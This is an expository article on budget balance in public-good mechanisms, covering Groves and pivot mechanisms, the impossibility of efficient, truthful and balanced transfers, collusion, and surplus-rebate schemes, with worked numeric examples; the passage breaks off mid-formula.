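# Budget balance in public-good mechanisms: why transfers must sum to zero and what that rules out

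## Public goods, transfers and what it means for them to sum to zero

A public-good mechanism is a set of rules by which a group decides whether to provide something all its members will share, and how much each member pays. Members send messages, usually statements of what the good is worth to them, and the rules use these messages to determine the decision and the payments. Budget balance requires the payments to sum to zero after the project's cost is covered, so that whatever some members pay in, others receive. Economists have studied this requirement since the 1970s because it conflicts with two other things a group wants, honest messages and the right decision.

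The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition, under which a good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A streetlight meets both conditions, a bowl of rice meets neither, and a film in a cinema meets only the first, because the cinema can turn people away. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* use a wider definition, under which a public good is any shared decision that affects the utility of more than one person, such as the size of the flat two roommates rent. The wider definition is enough for the theory of mechanisms, which needs only a single decision that applies to everyone.

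People left to themselves tend to pay too little for public goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station never goes on air, although together they value it at 200.

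### Three neighbours and a bridge

Ana, Ben and Cal are considering building a footbridge over the stream behind their houses. It would cost 90, split equally, so each would owe 30 before any further payments. The bridge is worth 70 to Ana, 25 to Ben and 20 to Cal. A person's net value is the project's value to that person minus their share of the cost, so Ana's net value is 40, Ben's is −5 and Cal's is −10, for a total of 25. Not building gives everyone a net value of 0. Building is therefore the efficient decision, meaning the one with the largest sum of net values. A person's type is what they privately know about their own value, here a single number.

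The transfer t_i is the money person i receives under the mechanism, separate from the cost share already counted. A negative transfer is a tax. Narahari (2012), in *The Quasilinear Environment*, uses this convention. Other sources, including *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), define t_i as what the person pays, so anyone comparing formulas needs to check the sign convention.

Person i's utility is then

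u_i = v_i + t_i,

where v_i is the net value of whatever the group decides (zero if there is no bridge). Economists call this form quasi-linear utility. It makes a unit of money worth the same to everyone, and it makes Ana's value for the bridge independent of how rich she is. That is a real restriction, since most people would pay more for a bridge if they had more money. In return, the efficient decision stays the same however the group divides its money, so one can ask "should they build?" without first asking who deserves what.

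Subtracting the cost shares before adding up people's values can change the decision. Narahari gives an example with two people, a project costing 50 and equal shares of 25, where each person values the project at either 20 or 60. If both values are 20, each person would lose 5 after paying their share, so the group should drop the project, even though the gross values add up to 40, which is above zero and might suggest building.

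The cost shares also explain why authors state budget balance in two ways that look different. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, required people's taxes to add up to the cost of the public goods that the government buys. Narahari requires transfers to add up to zero. A tax in Groves and Ledyard's sense is a person's whole bill, cost share included. Ana's bill is 30 − t_A, Ben's is 30 − t_B and Cal's is 30 − t_C, and together the bills come to

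90 − (t_A + t_B + t_C),

which equals 90 exactly when the transfers sum to zero. Suppose Ana pays 55 in all, Ben 20 and Cal 15. These bills add up to 90. In terms of transfers, Ana has paid 25 beyond her share, while Ben has got 10 of his share back and Cal 15 of his, and −25 + 10 + 15 = 0. If they do not build, the cost and the shares are all zero and the two statements agree again.

### Samuelson's condition and Lindahl's prices

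A yes-or-no project is worth building if the members' values add up to more than its cost. The three neighbours' values for the bridge add up to 115, and it costs 90. It is worth building even though none of them would buy it alone, because all three can use the same bridge.

Many public goods can be provided in different amounts, and the test then applies to each extra unit. Paul Samuelson's 1954 condition is that the amounts of money members would give up for one more unit must add up to the cost of that unit. If the total is more than the cost, the group can buy the unit and divide the bill so that each member pays less than they were willing to, which leaves everyone better off. If the total is less than the cost, everyone can gain from buying one unit fewer.

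The lecture notes *Lindahl Equilibrium* work through an example in which five homeowners on a lake want to spray against mosquitoes, at $40 a tank. If x tanks a week are already being sprayed, the homeowners would pay 30 − x, 27 − x, 24 − x, 21 − x and 18 − x dollars for another. No homeowner would buy even one tank alone, since the most anyone would pay for it is $30. Together they would pay 120 − 5x dollars for another tank, which equals the $40 price at x = 16, so the efficient amount is 16 tanks a week.

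At 16 tanks, the five would pay 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2 dollars for one more tank, a total of 40 dollars. Suppose the homeowners' association charges each of them that amount per tank as a personal price and asks each how many tanks she wants in total. Each wants 16, and the money collected exactly covers the bill.

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed such prices in 1919. In *Just Taxation*, Lindahl (1958) asked how two groups of taxpayers, one relatively well-off and one relatively poor, should divide the total cost of the collective goods. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship*, extended the idea to choices among separate alternatives, including yes-or-no projects. In that setting, a list of personal prices works if nobody's price exceeds his or her value and the prices together cover the cost. Usually many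 lists meet both conditions. For the bridge, 55, 20 and 15 work, and so do 45, 25 and 20.

Lindahl prices balance the budget by construction, but whoever sets them has to know each person's value. Samuelson pointed out that if the only way to learn the values is to ask, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Suppose the neighbours divide the 90 in proportion to the values they report. If all three are honest, Ana pays about 54.8. If she reports 46 instead of 70, the reports still add up to 91, so the bridge is built and she pays about 45.5. Ben and Cal can reason the same way, and if all three understate their values enough, the total falls below 90 and the bridge is not built.

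One way to remove the incentive to misreport is to charge each person a price that his or her own report cannot change. Delacrétaz and colleagues illustrate this with two readers, Paul and William, who value a paper at 3 and 2. Writing the paper costs 4. Paul pays 2, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the paper written, and William likewise pays 1. Neither can gain by lying. Each payment is also the smallest Lindahl price for that reader, but together they total 3, which is 1 less than the cost.

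### Exact balance and its weaker forms

Authors use "budget balance" for several conditions of different strength.

- Exact balance: transfers sum to zero at every profile of reports, that is, for every list of values the members might state. Transfers of −25, 10 and 15 sum to 0.
- No deficit: transfers sum to zero or less. A tax of 15 on Ana, with nothing going to Ben or Cal, sums to −15. The group needs no outside money, but it has lost 15.
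- Balance in expectation: transfers sum to zero on average over people's types. If they sum to +12 in half of all cases and to −12 in the other half, the average is 0, and half the time somebody has to find 12.

From here on, unqualified "budget balance" means exact balance. Narahari and *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) both mention "weak budget balance" as another name for the no-deficit condition. The similar names cause a good deal of confusion, because a mechanism can meet the weak condition while destroying most of the group's gains.

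In some settings, transfers that run no deficit on average can be replaced by transfers that sum to zero in every case. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves this for trading mechanisms in which honest reporting is best on average, provided each person's type is statistically independent of everyone else's. The new transfers keep each person's average payment, given that person's own type, the same, but change how payments vary around that average so that one person's increases offset another's decreases. They may leave someone worse off in a particular case than if that person had stayed out.

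A mechanism may balance its budget whatever messages people send, or only when they send the ones the theory predicts. The theory usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, a list of messages from which no single person gains by switching. Suppose the neighbours put money in a box, build the bridge if the box holds at least 90, and lose the money if it holds less. Contributions of 55, 20 and 15 form an equilibrium, because anyone who puts in less loses both the contribution and the bridge. The box then holds exactly the cost, so the budget balances. But if Cal misjudges and puts in 5, the box holds 80, there is no bridge, and transfers sum to −80.

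Groves and Ledyard designed tax rules for groups of three or more. The taxes add up to the cost of the public good whatever messages the members send, in equilibrium or out of it. Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, argue that this should be the standard, because groups will seldom be exactly in equilibrium. In the experiments they review, several mechanisms with attractive equilibria converged slowly or not at all, and along the way some produced outcomes that the group could not afford or that left people far worse off than they would have been without the mechanism.

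### The utilities the neighbours can reach

Without transfers, the neighbours have two possible outcomes. The utilities of Ana, Ben and Cal are (40, −5, −10) if they build and (0, 0, 0) if they do not. Transfers make many other combinations of utilities possible.

| What happens | Transfers | Utilities | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bridge, no transfers | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, no transfers | 0, 0, 0 | 40, −5, −10 | 25 |
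| Bridge, balanced transfers | −25, 10, 15 | 15, 5, 5 | 25 |
| Bridge, Ana taxed and the money burned | −15, 0, 0 | 25, −5, −10 | 10 |
| Bridge, an outsider compensates Ben and Cal | 0, 5, 10 | 40, 0, 0 | 40 |

Balanced transfers move utility around without changing the total. If the neighbours build the bridge, they can reach any three utilities that sum to 25, and if they don't, any three that sum to 0. With one axis for each neighbour, the reachable points form two parallel planes. If the group burns money, it ends up below the plane for its decision. To get above the plane, it needs a deficit that an outsider is willing to cover. In the last row of the table, subtracting the 15 that the outsider pays brings the total back to 25.

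An outcome is fully efficient if no other outcome within the group's means would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Narahari states as a lemma that, with quasi-linear utility, an outcome is fully efficient if and only if the decision is efficient and the transfers sum to zero. If the decision is inefficient, the group can switch to an efficient one, use transfers to keep everyone else at their old utility, and give the whole gain to one person. If the decision is efficient but money has left the group, everyone would be better off if the group kept that money and split it equally. In the table, splitting the 15 that was burned would change the utilities from (25, −5, −10) to (30, 0, −5). If the decision is efficient and the transfers sum to zero, total utility is as high as it can be without outside money, so one person can gain only if another loses. This highest total, 25 for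 the bridge, is called the first-best.

The model allows transfers of any size, but people have limited cash. Suppose Ana has only 40. After paying her share of 30, she has 10 left, but compensating Ben and Cal for their losses takes 15. The bridge then cannot be built with balanced transfers that leave all three at least as well off as without it. No one can be made better off than at (0, 0, 0), the payoffs without the bridge, unless someone else is made worse off. Narahari's lemma therefore fails, because this outcome is efficient in that sense even though building would raise the total by 25.

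*Public Goods and Private Goods* gives an example in which the amount of the public good can vary. Two people share 3 units of money, each unit of the public good costs 1, and each person's utility is his or her own money plus the square root of the amount provided. Total utility is highest, at 4, when one unit is provided. The pair can then divide the remaining 2 units of money to reach any split of utility between (3, 1) and (1, 3). At (3, 1) the first person holds all the remaining money, so that person can gain more only if less of the public good is provided. The most the first person can get this way is 3.25, which leaves the second with 0.5 and lowers the total to 3.75.

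Wealth and participation are two of the three restrictions that rule out parts of the planes. If every neighbour may refuse an outcome that is worse than no bridge, only the triangle with corners (25, 0, 0), (0, 25, 0) and (0, 0, 25) remains, and an equal split of the cost falls outside it. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the legitimacy of coercion for the financing of public goods*, takes it as established that efficient outcomes are impossible when people have private information and participation constraints apply, and asks whether one should impose those constraints.

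Requiring honest reporting restricts the transfers most. Whoever sets them does not know that the values are 70, 25 and 20, so the rules must give people a reason to report their values truthfully. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmstrom 1979) proves that when the possible values form a smoothly connected set, only Groves mechanisms decide efficiently and make honesty best for each person whatever the others report. These mechanisms pay each person the others' reported net value plus a term independent of that person's own report. In general their transfers do not sum to zero. The tax of 15 on Ana in the table comes from the best-known Groves mechanism, the pivot mechanism, and equals the loss that her report imposes on Ben and Cal.

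At least one of these requirements therefore has to be relaxed, and economists disagree about which. Some keep honest reporting and the efficient decision, let a surplus arise, and look for formulas that rebate most of it to the members. Others require only that honesty be best on average, given what people believe about one another, which allows exact balance. Groves and Ledyard dropped the requirement that each person have a best message whatever the others do, and accepted good outcomes in Nash equilibrium instead. Others keep the budget balanced and tolerate some wrong decisions. In a vote with fixed cost shares, for example, Ben and Cal would vote the bridge down two to one. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, found that voting can do better than this example suggests when people have only two possible values and the number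 of yes votes required is chosen to suit the welfare weights. Some economists also propose bringing in money from outside the group, which leaves open who should supply it.

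## Why truthful reporting, efficient choice and zero-sum transfers cannot be combined

Without transfers, Ana has reason to report any figure that gets the bridge built, since she gains 40 and bears none of the 15 that Ben and Cal lose. Ben and Cal have reason to report losses large enough to stop it. In 1973 Theodore Groves published a system of transfers that removes both incentives to misreport by tying each person's utility to the reported net values of everyone else.

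### Groves transfers

The group takes the decision d with the largest sum of reported net values. Write r_j(d) for the net value that person j reports for d. Person i receives

t_i = [sum of r_j(d) over everyone except i] + h_i,

where h_i may depend on the others' reports in any way but not on i's own. If v_i(d) is i's true net value, i's utility is

v_i(d) + [sum of r_j(d) over everyone except i] + h_i.

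Nothing i reports can change h_i, so i's report can only change the decision. i prefers the decision that maximises v_i(d) plus the others' reported net values. If i reports honestly, the group chooses that decision, so no other report can leave i better off. This holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Holmstrom credits the general proof to Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*. Edward Clarke had proved it earlier for types that consist of a single number.

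With the simplest choice, h_i = 0, Ana would pay 15, Ben would receive 30 and Cal would receive 35. Each neighbour would then have a utility of 25, the total net value of the bridge, but somebody outside the group would have to supply 50.

The pivot mechanism avoids this by setting h_i to minus the largest total the others could have reached without i's report. Each person then pays the loss their report causes the others, and pays nothing if it does not change the decision. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, describe those who pay as people whose existence makes others worse off.

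| Person | Others' total with the bridge | Others' best total alone | Transfer | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | −15 | 0 (no bridge) | −15 | 25 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | −5 |
| Cal | 35 | 35 | 0 | −10 |

Ana pays 15 whether she reports 16 or 1,000, and if she reports less than 15, she loses a bridge that is worth 25 to her after the tax. To stop the bridge, Ben would have to report a net value below −30, and he would then pay 30 to avoid a loss of 5. No one receives a positive transfer, because the others could always have made the same decision without that person, so the pivot mechanism never runs a deficit. But Ana's 15 leaves the group, which keeps only 10 of its gain of 25.

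### Why the neighbours cannot simply share the tax

If everyone still reported truthfully, splitting Ana's 15 equally would keep the full gain of 25 in the group and leave Ben with 0.

Ben can do better by reporting −20 instead of −5. The reports now add up to 10, so the group still builds. Ana's tax rises to 30, the total that Ben and Cal now appear to lose, and each neighbour's rebate rises from 5 to 10. Ben ends with −5 + 10 = 5 instead of 0. He gains because his lie raises the tax that Ana pays, and he receives a third of it.

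Cal has the same incentive. Suppose Ben and Cal each report −25, which would benefit either of them if the other were honest. The reports now add up to −10, so the bridge isn't built. Ben and Cal each pay 15 for blocking it, everyone gets 10 back, and the utilities are 10, −5 and −5. The transfers sum to zero, but the whole gain of 25 from building the bridge is lost.

Truthful reporting and efficient choice leave little freedom in setting the transfers. If Ben's and Cal's reports stay at −5 and −10, Ana's transfer can take only two values, one with the bridge and one without. If two of her reports led to the same decision but different transfers, she would always send the one with the higher transfer. The efficient rule is to build when her net value is above 15. Ana must therefore prefer the bridge with its transfer when her value is slightly above 15, and no bridge with the other transfer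 when it is slightly below. Both can hold only if her transfer is exactly 15 lower with the bridge than without it. The Groves formula gives the same difference, so any other formula can differ from it only by a lump sum that does not depend on her report.

This reasoning requires that Ana's value could be any number around 15. If it could only be 10 or 40, any tax between 10 and 40 would give her no reason to misreport. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that only Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof when people may have any continuous value function. Holmstrom's theorem covers smoothly connected sets, in which a smooth path joins any two value functions. These include all convex sets, such as types drawn from an interval or all concave functions. Smoothness matters because, in Holmstrom's counterexample, a kink in one person's values allows non-Groves transfers.

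A person's rebate therefore cannot depend on their own report. Rebate formulas that meet this condition can return much of a surplus, but generally not all of it.

Requiring honesty to be a best reply only when the others are also honest, whatever their types, does not help either. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that this apparently weaker condition is equivalent to requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, because any reports the others might send would be honest for some types they might have.

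### The balance test

The total of the Groves transfers has a simple form. Person j's reported net value appears in the transfers of all n − 1 other people, so

t_1 + … + t_n = (n − 1) W + h_1 + … + h_n,

where W is the largest total net value the group can reach, as a function of everyone's type. Transfers sum to zero at every profile only if the h terms cancel (n − 1) W everywhere. Since each h_i omits i's type, W must be a sum of functions that each omit one person's type. Conversely, if W = g_1 + … + g_n and g_i omits i's type, then setting h_i = −(n − 1) g_i balances the budget. Whether balance is possible thus depends only on W, and anyone can check it before designing any transfers.

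Take two people whose net values for a yes-or-no project, a and b, can lie anywhere in an interval that contains −1 and 2. W is a + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If W were a function of a alone plus a function of b alone, raising a from −1 to 2 would add the same amount to W whatever b was. When b is 2, it adds 3, because W goes from 1 to 4. When b is −1, it adds only 1, because W goes from 0 to 1. Put as one sum over the four corners, separability requires

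W(2, 2) − W(2, −1) − W(−1, 2) + W(−1, −1) = 0,

and the actual values are 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. No efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can balance the budget for these two people.

The same sum gives a lower limit on the waste. The h terms cancel, so the total transfers at the four corners, combined with the same signs, must also come to 2. If no outside money is available, each total is zero or negative, so the surpluses in the two cases of disagreement must add up to at least 2. The project is worth 1 in each of those cases, so a mechanism without a deficit wastes at least the whole gain on average over the two. The pivot mechanism wastes the whole gain in each, because the person who values the project at 2 pays 1 for overriding the other.

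If −1 and 2 were the only possible values, the pair would need no transfers. Someone with 2 gets the project by saying so, and someone with −1 has no reason to claim 2. Values in between create the need for transfers. For example, a person with 0.5 who faces someone with −1 should not get the project, but without transfers could get it by claiming 2.

Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, use the corner sum for any number of people to show that the combination remains impossible even if the group may lose money up to a cap. In their construction for three people, each person's net value is either 10 or −30. A single opponent makes building inefficient, so W is 30 if all three are in favour and 0 in the other seven cases. Since (n − 1) W is 60 when all three are in favour, the surpluses in the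 four cases with one or three opponents must add up to at least 60. In at least one of those cases, the group therefore builds nothing and still loses 15 or more. Under the pivot mechanism, a lone opponent pays 20. Multiplying all the values by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand, so no fixed cap can hold if values have no limit. A cap that varies with what people gain from the decision also fails, because the decision gives everyone zero in all four cases. If nobody can value any option below zero, however, the pivot mechanism's surplus never exceeds the total value of the decision.

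### Projects of variable size

Many public goods come in amounts, and small changes in people's types then lead to small changes in the decision. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, turned the balance test into calculus for this setting. Let K be the amount of the good, let each person's type θ_i be a number in an open interval, and let v_i(K, θ_i) be the net value. Write K*(θ) for the efficient amount. A smooth, balanced, efficient and strategy-proof mechanism exists if and only if

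Σ_i ∂^(n−1)/∂θ_−i [ (∂v_i/∂K) · (∂K*/∂θ_i) ] = 0

at every profile, where ∂^(n−1)/∂θ_−i means differentiating once with respect to every type except i's. The bracket is the rate at which i's transfer has to fall as i's reported type rises if honesty is to pay.

In terms of W, the condition is that differentiating W once with respect to each person's type gives zero. This is the corner sum on a very small scale: a function that omits θ_i disappears when one differentiates with respect to θ_i, and if W is a sum of such functions, nothing survives all n steps. For two people the derivative works out to

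∂²W/∂θ_1∂θ_2 = −(∂²v_1/∂K² + ∂²v_2/∂K²) · (∂K*/∂θ_1) · (∂K*/∂θ_2).

Laffont and Maskin assume that each person can always shift the amount of the public good a little by changing his or her report, and that the second derivatives do not cancel. Then no factor is zero, so no two-person group's transfers can sum to zero. The assumptions exclude only degenerate cases, such as a group whose members all want the same amount whatever their types.

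### The quadratic exception

With three or more people there is an exception, which Groves and Loeb found in 1975. Suppose that person i's net value is θ_i K − K²/2. The efficient amount is the sum of the types divided by n, and

W = (θ_1 + … + θ_n)² / 2n.

Expanding the square gives only terms such as θ_1² and θ_1θ_2, which involve at most two people. With three people, every term therefore leaves out at least one of them, so W passes the test. It fails with two people because θ_1θ_2 involves both.

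Let R_i be the sum of the others' types, Q_i the sum of the squares of their types, and P_i the sum of the products of all pairs among them. Then the transfers

t_i = (1/n²) [ θ_i R_i − (n − 1) θ_i²/2 + Q_i/2 − 2P_i/(n − 2) ]

keep everyone honest and sum to zero at every profile. The terms that contain θ_i are the ones honesty requires. The rest depend only on the others' types and serve to cancel the total, and the division by n − 2 rules out a two-person version.

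Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are choosing how many lamps to put along their lane. K lamps cost 3K²/2, split equally, and each lamp is worth 9 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 3 to Cal. They put up 6 lamps, for a total net value of 54. If θ_i is the value of a lamp to person i, and j and k are the other two people, then person i pays a pivot tax of (2θ_i − θ_j − θ_k)²/36 and receives a rebate of (θ_j − θ_k)²/12.

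| Person | Value per lamp | Pivot tax | Rebate | Transfer | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 34.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Cal | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The taxes bring in 4.5 and the rebates pay out 4.5. If Ana claimed 12 per lamp, the neighbours would install 7 lamps, her transfer would fall to −5.5, and her utility would drop to 33. Cal, who cares little for lamps, ends up slightly worse off than with no lamps.

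The exception depends on which part of the value function is unknown. If the unknown type governs how fast the value of extra units falls, so that net value is K − θ_i K², then W is n² divided by four times the sum of the types. This expression cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out one person's type, and Laffont and Maskin prove that balance is therefore impossible. They found the same for several other families, including one with a cubic term in place of the square, and conjectured in a footnote that the quadratic exception was the only non-trivial case that permits balance.

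The conjecture is false for groups of four or more. Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, found new families by tying balance to polynomials of order less than n − 1. Suppose each person's net value is θ_i K minus a cost share that is the same for everyone. The efficient amount then depends only on S, the sum of the types, and W passes the test if that amount is a polynomial in S of order less than n − 1. With three people, the amount can be at most linear in S, which is the quadratic case again. With four, it can also be a second-order polynomial. For example, if each of four people has a cost share of (2/3)K^(3/2) and types are positive, the efficient amount is S²/16 and W is S³/48. Expanding S³ gives terms that each contain at most three different types, so every term omits at least one of the four people.

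These families are still narrow, because the group has to know in advance that everyone's values have one particular shape, with only one unknown number per person.

### How general the failure is

Green and Laffont showed in the late 1970s that no Groves mechanism always balances the budget if people may have any value function. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, showed that the failures are not rare. In a broad class of problems with transferable money, any strategy-proof mechanism gives inefficient outcomes virtually everywhere.

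Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to ordinary exchange of private goods. Their result applies to continuous mechanisms, in which a small change in reports causes a small change in the outcome, and to indecomposable economies, which cannot be divided into groups with no possible conflict of interest between them. In such economies, every continuous mechanism that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy is inefficient on an open and dense set of preference profiles. This means that arbitrarily close to any profile there is another where the outcome is inefficient, and the outcome is also inefficient at every profile sufficiently close to that one. The result also covers mechanisms that ask for messages other than reports of preferences, as long as each person has a dominant message.

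Two villages with separate streams and bridges show why indecomposability matters. Each village can run the pivot mechanism and give its surplus to the other, whose members cannot affect the size of that surplus. Everyone still has reason to report truthfully, and transfers across the two villages sum to zero. *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) describes a version within a single group, in which one member has no say in the decision and receives the others' surplus or covers their deficit.

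"Open and dense" describes where the failures occur but gives little indication of their size. In the lamp example, the plain pivot mechanism would collect some money at every profile except those where all three types are equal, but at the types 9, 6 and 3 it would burn only 4.5 out of 54. Yes-or-no projects behave differently because the decision does not change gradually with the reports. If the neighbours' net values for the bridge were 40, 10 and 5, nobody's report would change the decision and nobody would pay, and this would still be true after small changes in the values. The pivot mechanism is therefore fully efficient over whole regions of types, and losses occur where people disagree.

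### Collusion by the whole group

Laffont and Maskin (1980) prove that an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism resists joint misreporting by the whole group if and only if its transfers always sum to zero.

The members' total utility is the true total value of the decision plus the sum of the transfers. If that sum is always zero, the group does best when the decision is efficient, which honest reports already ensure. If the sum varies with the reports, the members can gain by misreporting together. Total value peaks at the efficient amount, so a very small misreport barely lowers it but changes the sum of the transfers roughly in proportion to the size of the misreport. The group therefore has no incentive to misreport only if the sum is constant, and a constant sum can be set to zero.

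Under the pivot mechanism, the three neighbours can easily gain by agreeing that Ben and Cal will falsely report 0 instead of −5 and −10. The group still builds the bridge, which is the right decision, but Ana no longer pays a tax because her report no longer imposes a loss on anyone. She gains 15, which she can share with Ben and Cal, who lose nothing by lying.

If part of the group lies, it can harm the rest. If Ben and Cal each report −50, the bridge is not built, and neither of them pays anything, because either report alone would have stopped it. Together they avoid a loss of 15, and Ana loses the 25 she would have kept after tax.

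Balancing the transfers does not protect against this kind of coalition. With the balanced transfers for the lamps, Ana can report 7.5 instead of 9, and Ben 7.5 instead of 6. The number of lamps stays at 6, but Cal pays 2.25 instead of 1.5, and the other two have 0.75 more to divide. Laffont and Maskin prove that, under their assumptions for two-person groups, no smooth, efficient, strategy-proof mechanism resists manipulation by even a single pair. For four people with quadratic values, they construct transfers that three of the four cannot manipulate together. But they prove that no such mechanism can resist both a coalition and the same coalition with one more member. Transfers that resist those three therefore cannot resist all four, as balanced transfers would, so they cannot balance.

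## The case for letting a surplus arise and returning most of it

One response to the impossibility is to give up only exact balance. The group keeps a Groves mechanism and chooses the terms h_i so that the transfers never run a deficit and return as much of the surplus as possible.

Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, argues that when honesty is a dominant strategy, outcomes are predictable and people don't have to outguess one another. Nobody needs to know how likely different values are. In an auction the seller may welcome the payments, but when housemates decide who gets a shared car on Friday night, there is no seller, and the payments are "in a sense, actually waste". The no-deficit rule is needed because an outsider's subsidy could otherwise raise the members' utility without limit.

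### One nth of the smallest possible surplus

Martin Bailey proposed a rebate in 1997, and Cavallo proposed a version that never runs a deficit. It works in three steps.

1. The group runs the pivot mechanism.
2. For each person i, it holds the others' reports fixed and works out the surplus that would arise under every report i could have sent.
3. It takes the smallest of these surpluses and pays person i one nth of it.

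Steps 2 and 3 don't use person i's own report, so the rebate gives i no reason to change it. The actual surplus is one of those compared in step 2, so the smallest surplus cannot exceed it. Each of the n people therefore receives at most one nth of the actual surplus, and the rebates never add up to more than that surplus.

Suppose four housemates value the car at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The first gets it and pays the second-highest value, 8. Each housemate then gets back a quarter of the smallest payment possible given the other three reports. That payment is the second-highest of the other three values, which is 5 for the first two housemates and 8 for the other two. The rebates are 1.25, 1.25, 2 and 2, so 6.5 of the 8 goes back. In general, a group of n loses 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest values, and this loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

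### Why the bridge returns nothing

At the neighbours' true net values of 40, −5 and −10, Ana pays a tax of 15, which the group loses. If Ben had reported 10 instead of −5, his and Cal's reports would have summed to zero, and Ana would have paid no tax. The smallest surplus consistent with Ana's and Cal's reports is therefore zero, and so is Ben's rebate. Cal's rebate is also zero, because Cal could have removed the tax by reporting 5. Ana's is zero because, if Ana had reported 0, the group would have dropped the bridge and no one's report would have changed that decision.

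*Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) proves that the rebate for a yes-or-no project is always zero when the cost is shared equally. With unequal shares, the rebate can be positive. In the paper's example, a project costs 100, and the shares are 10, 40 and 50. The second and third people value it at 10 and 70, so their net values are −30 and 20. The first person can lose at most 10 from the project, which is too little to cancel the disagreement between the other two. The surplus is therefore at least 10 whatever the first person reports, and the mechanism can return a third of that 10 to the first person without causing a deficit.

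Under Bailey's original formula, each person receives one nth of the surplus that would arise if that person were absent. Without Ben, Ana would pay 10, and without Cal she would pay 5, so Ben would receive 3.33 and Cal 1.67. But if Ben's net value were 15, nobody would pay any tax, yet Ana and Ben would each be due 3.33, because a tax of 10 would arise if either were absent. Somebody outside the group would have to provide the 6.67.

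A single report can change the surplus more for the bridge than for the car. When one object goes to the highest bidder, the surplus is the second-highest value, and removing one bidder's report can lower it only to the third-highest, which is usually close when there are many bidders. The decision about the bridge depends on the total of all reports, so one large enough report on either side can settle it and wipe out the surplus, which means no surplus is certain from the others' reports alone.

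Guo and colleagues also prove that no deficit-free Groves mechanism gives the group at least as much total utility as the pivot mechanism in every case and more in some. Any such mechanism that returns part of Ana's 15 must therefore collect more than the pivot mechanism in some other case. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs the cases.

### Measuring the worst case

Researchers usually judge a mechanism by its worst case. *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects* (Moulin 2009) defines the efficiency loss as the largest ratio of the surplus to the total value that an efficient decision yields, across all possible members' values. (VCG, for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, is another name for the pivot mechanism.) The worst-case efficiency ratio is one minus this loss. A ratio of 0.9 means that the group keeps at least 90% of the first-best total,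 whatever its members' values.

For identical objects and people who want at most one each, Moulin found that the smallest loss falls exponentially with the number of people, unless there are about half as many objects as people. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, found the best rebates for bidders who want several units, provided that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. They proved that without that condition, nothing does better in the worst case than the pivot mechanism without rebates. Even in auctions, then, whether nearly all of the surplus can be returned depends on the structure of people's values.

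For public projects, the relative size of a loss depends on where utility is set to zero. If the group should not build, the total net value is 0, and a loss can't be expressed as a fraction of it. Researchers therefore count the money a group saves by not building as part of its utility. The first-best, S, is then the total value of the project or its cost, whichever is larger. For the bridge, S is 115 instead of 25, and Ana's tax of 15 is a loss of 13% instead of 60%. The ratios below therefore make losses look small whenever a project is worth only slightly more than it costs.

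By this measure the pivot mechanism guarantees only 1/n, which shrinks as the group grows. If Ana valued the bridge at 90 and the others had no use for it, she would pay 60 on top of her share, and the group would keep 30 out of 90.

### The best possible rule for three people

Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, asked how high the ratio could go. Under any Groves mechanism, each person's utility in these units is S minus a fee that depends only on the others' reports. (The fee is the earlier h_i with its sign reversed, plus a constant.) The n utilities therefore sum to nS minus the total fees. The fees must total at least (n − 1)S to avoid a deficit and at most (n − r)S to guarantee a ratio r.

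Suppose a project costs 1 and each of three people values it at 0 or 1. Four cases are then enough to find the limit. Each person pays a fee of a if neither of the other two reports 1, b if one of them does, and c if both do.

- If all three report 0, S is 1. Avoiding a deficit requires 3a ≥ 2, so a ≥ 2/3.
- If all three report 1, S is 3. The ratio requires 3c ≤ 3(3 − r), so c ≤ 3 − r.
- If two report 1, S is 2. Avoiding a deficit requires 2b + c ≥ 4, so 2b ≥ 1 + r.
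- If one reports 1, S is 1. The ratio requires a + 2b ≤ 3 − r.

Putting the first three into the fourth gives 2/3 + 1 + r ≤ 3 − r, so r cannot exceed 2/3.

Naroditskiy and colleagues then found a rule that reaches 2/3 for all possible values. If x and y are the other two people's values, with x the larger, and C is the cost, the fee is

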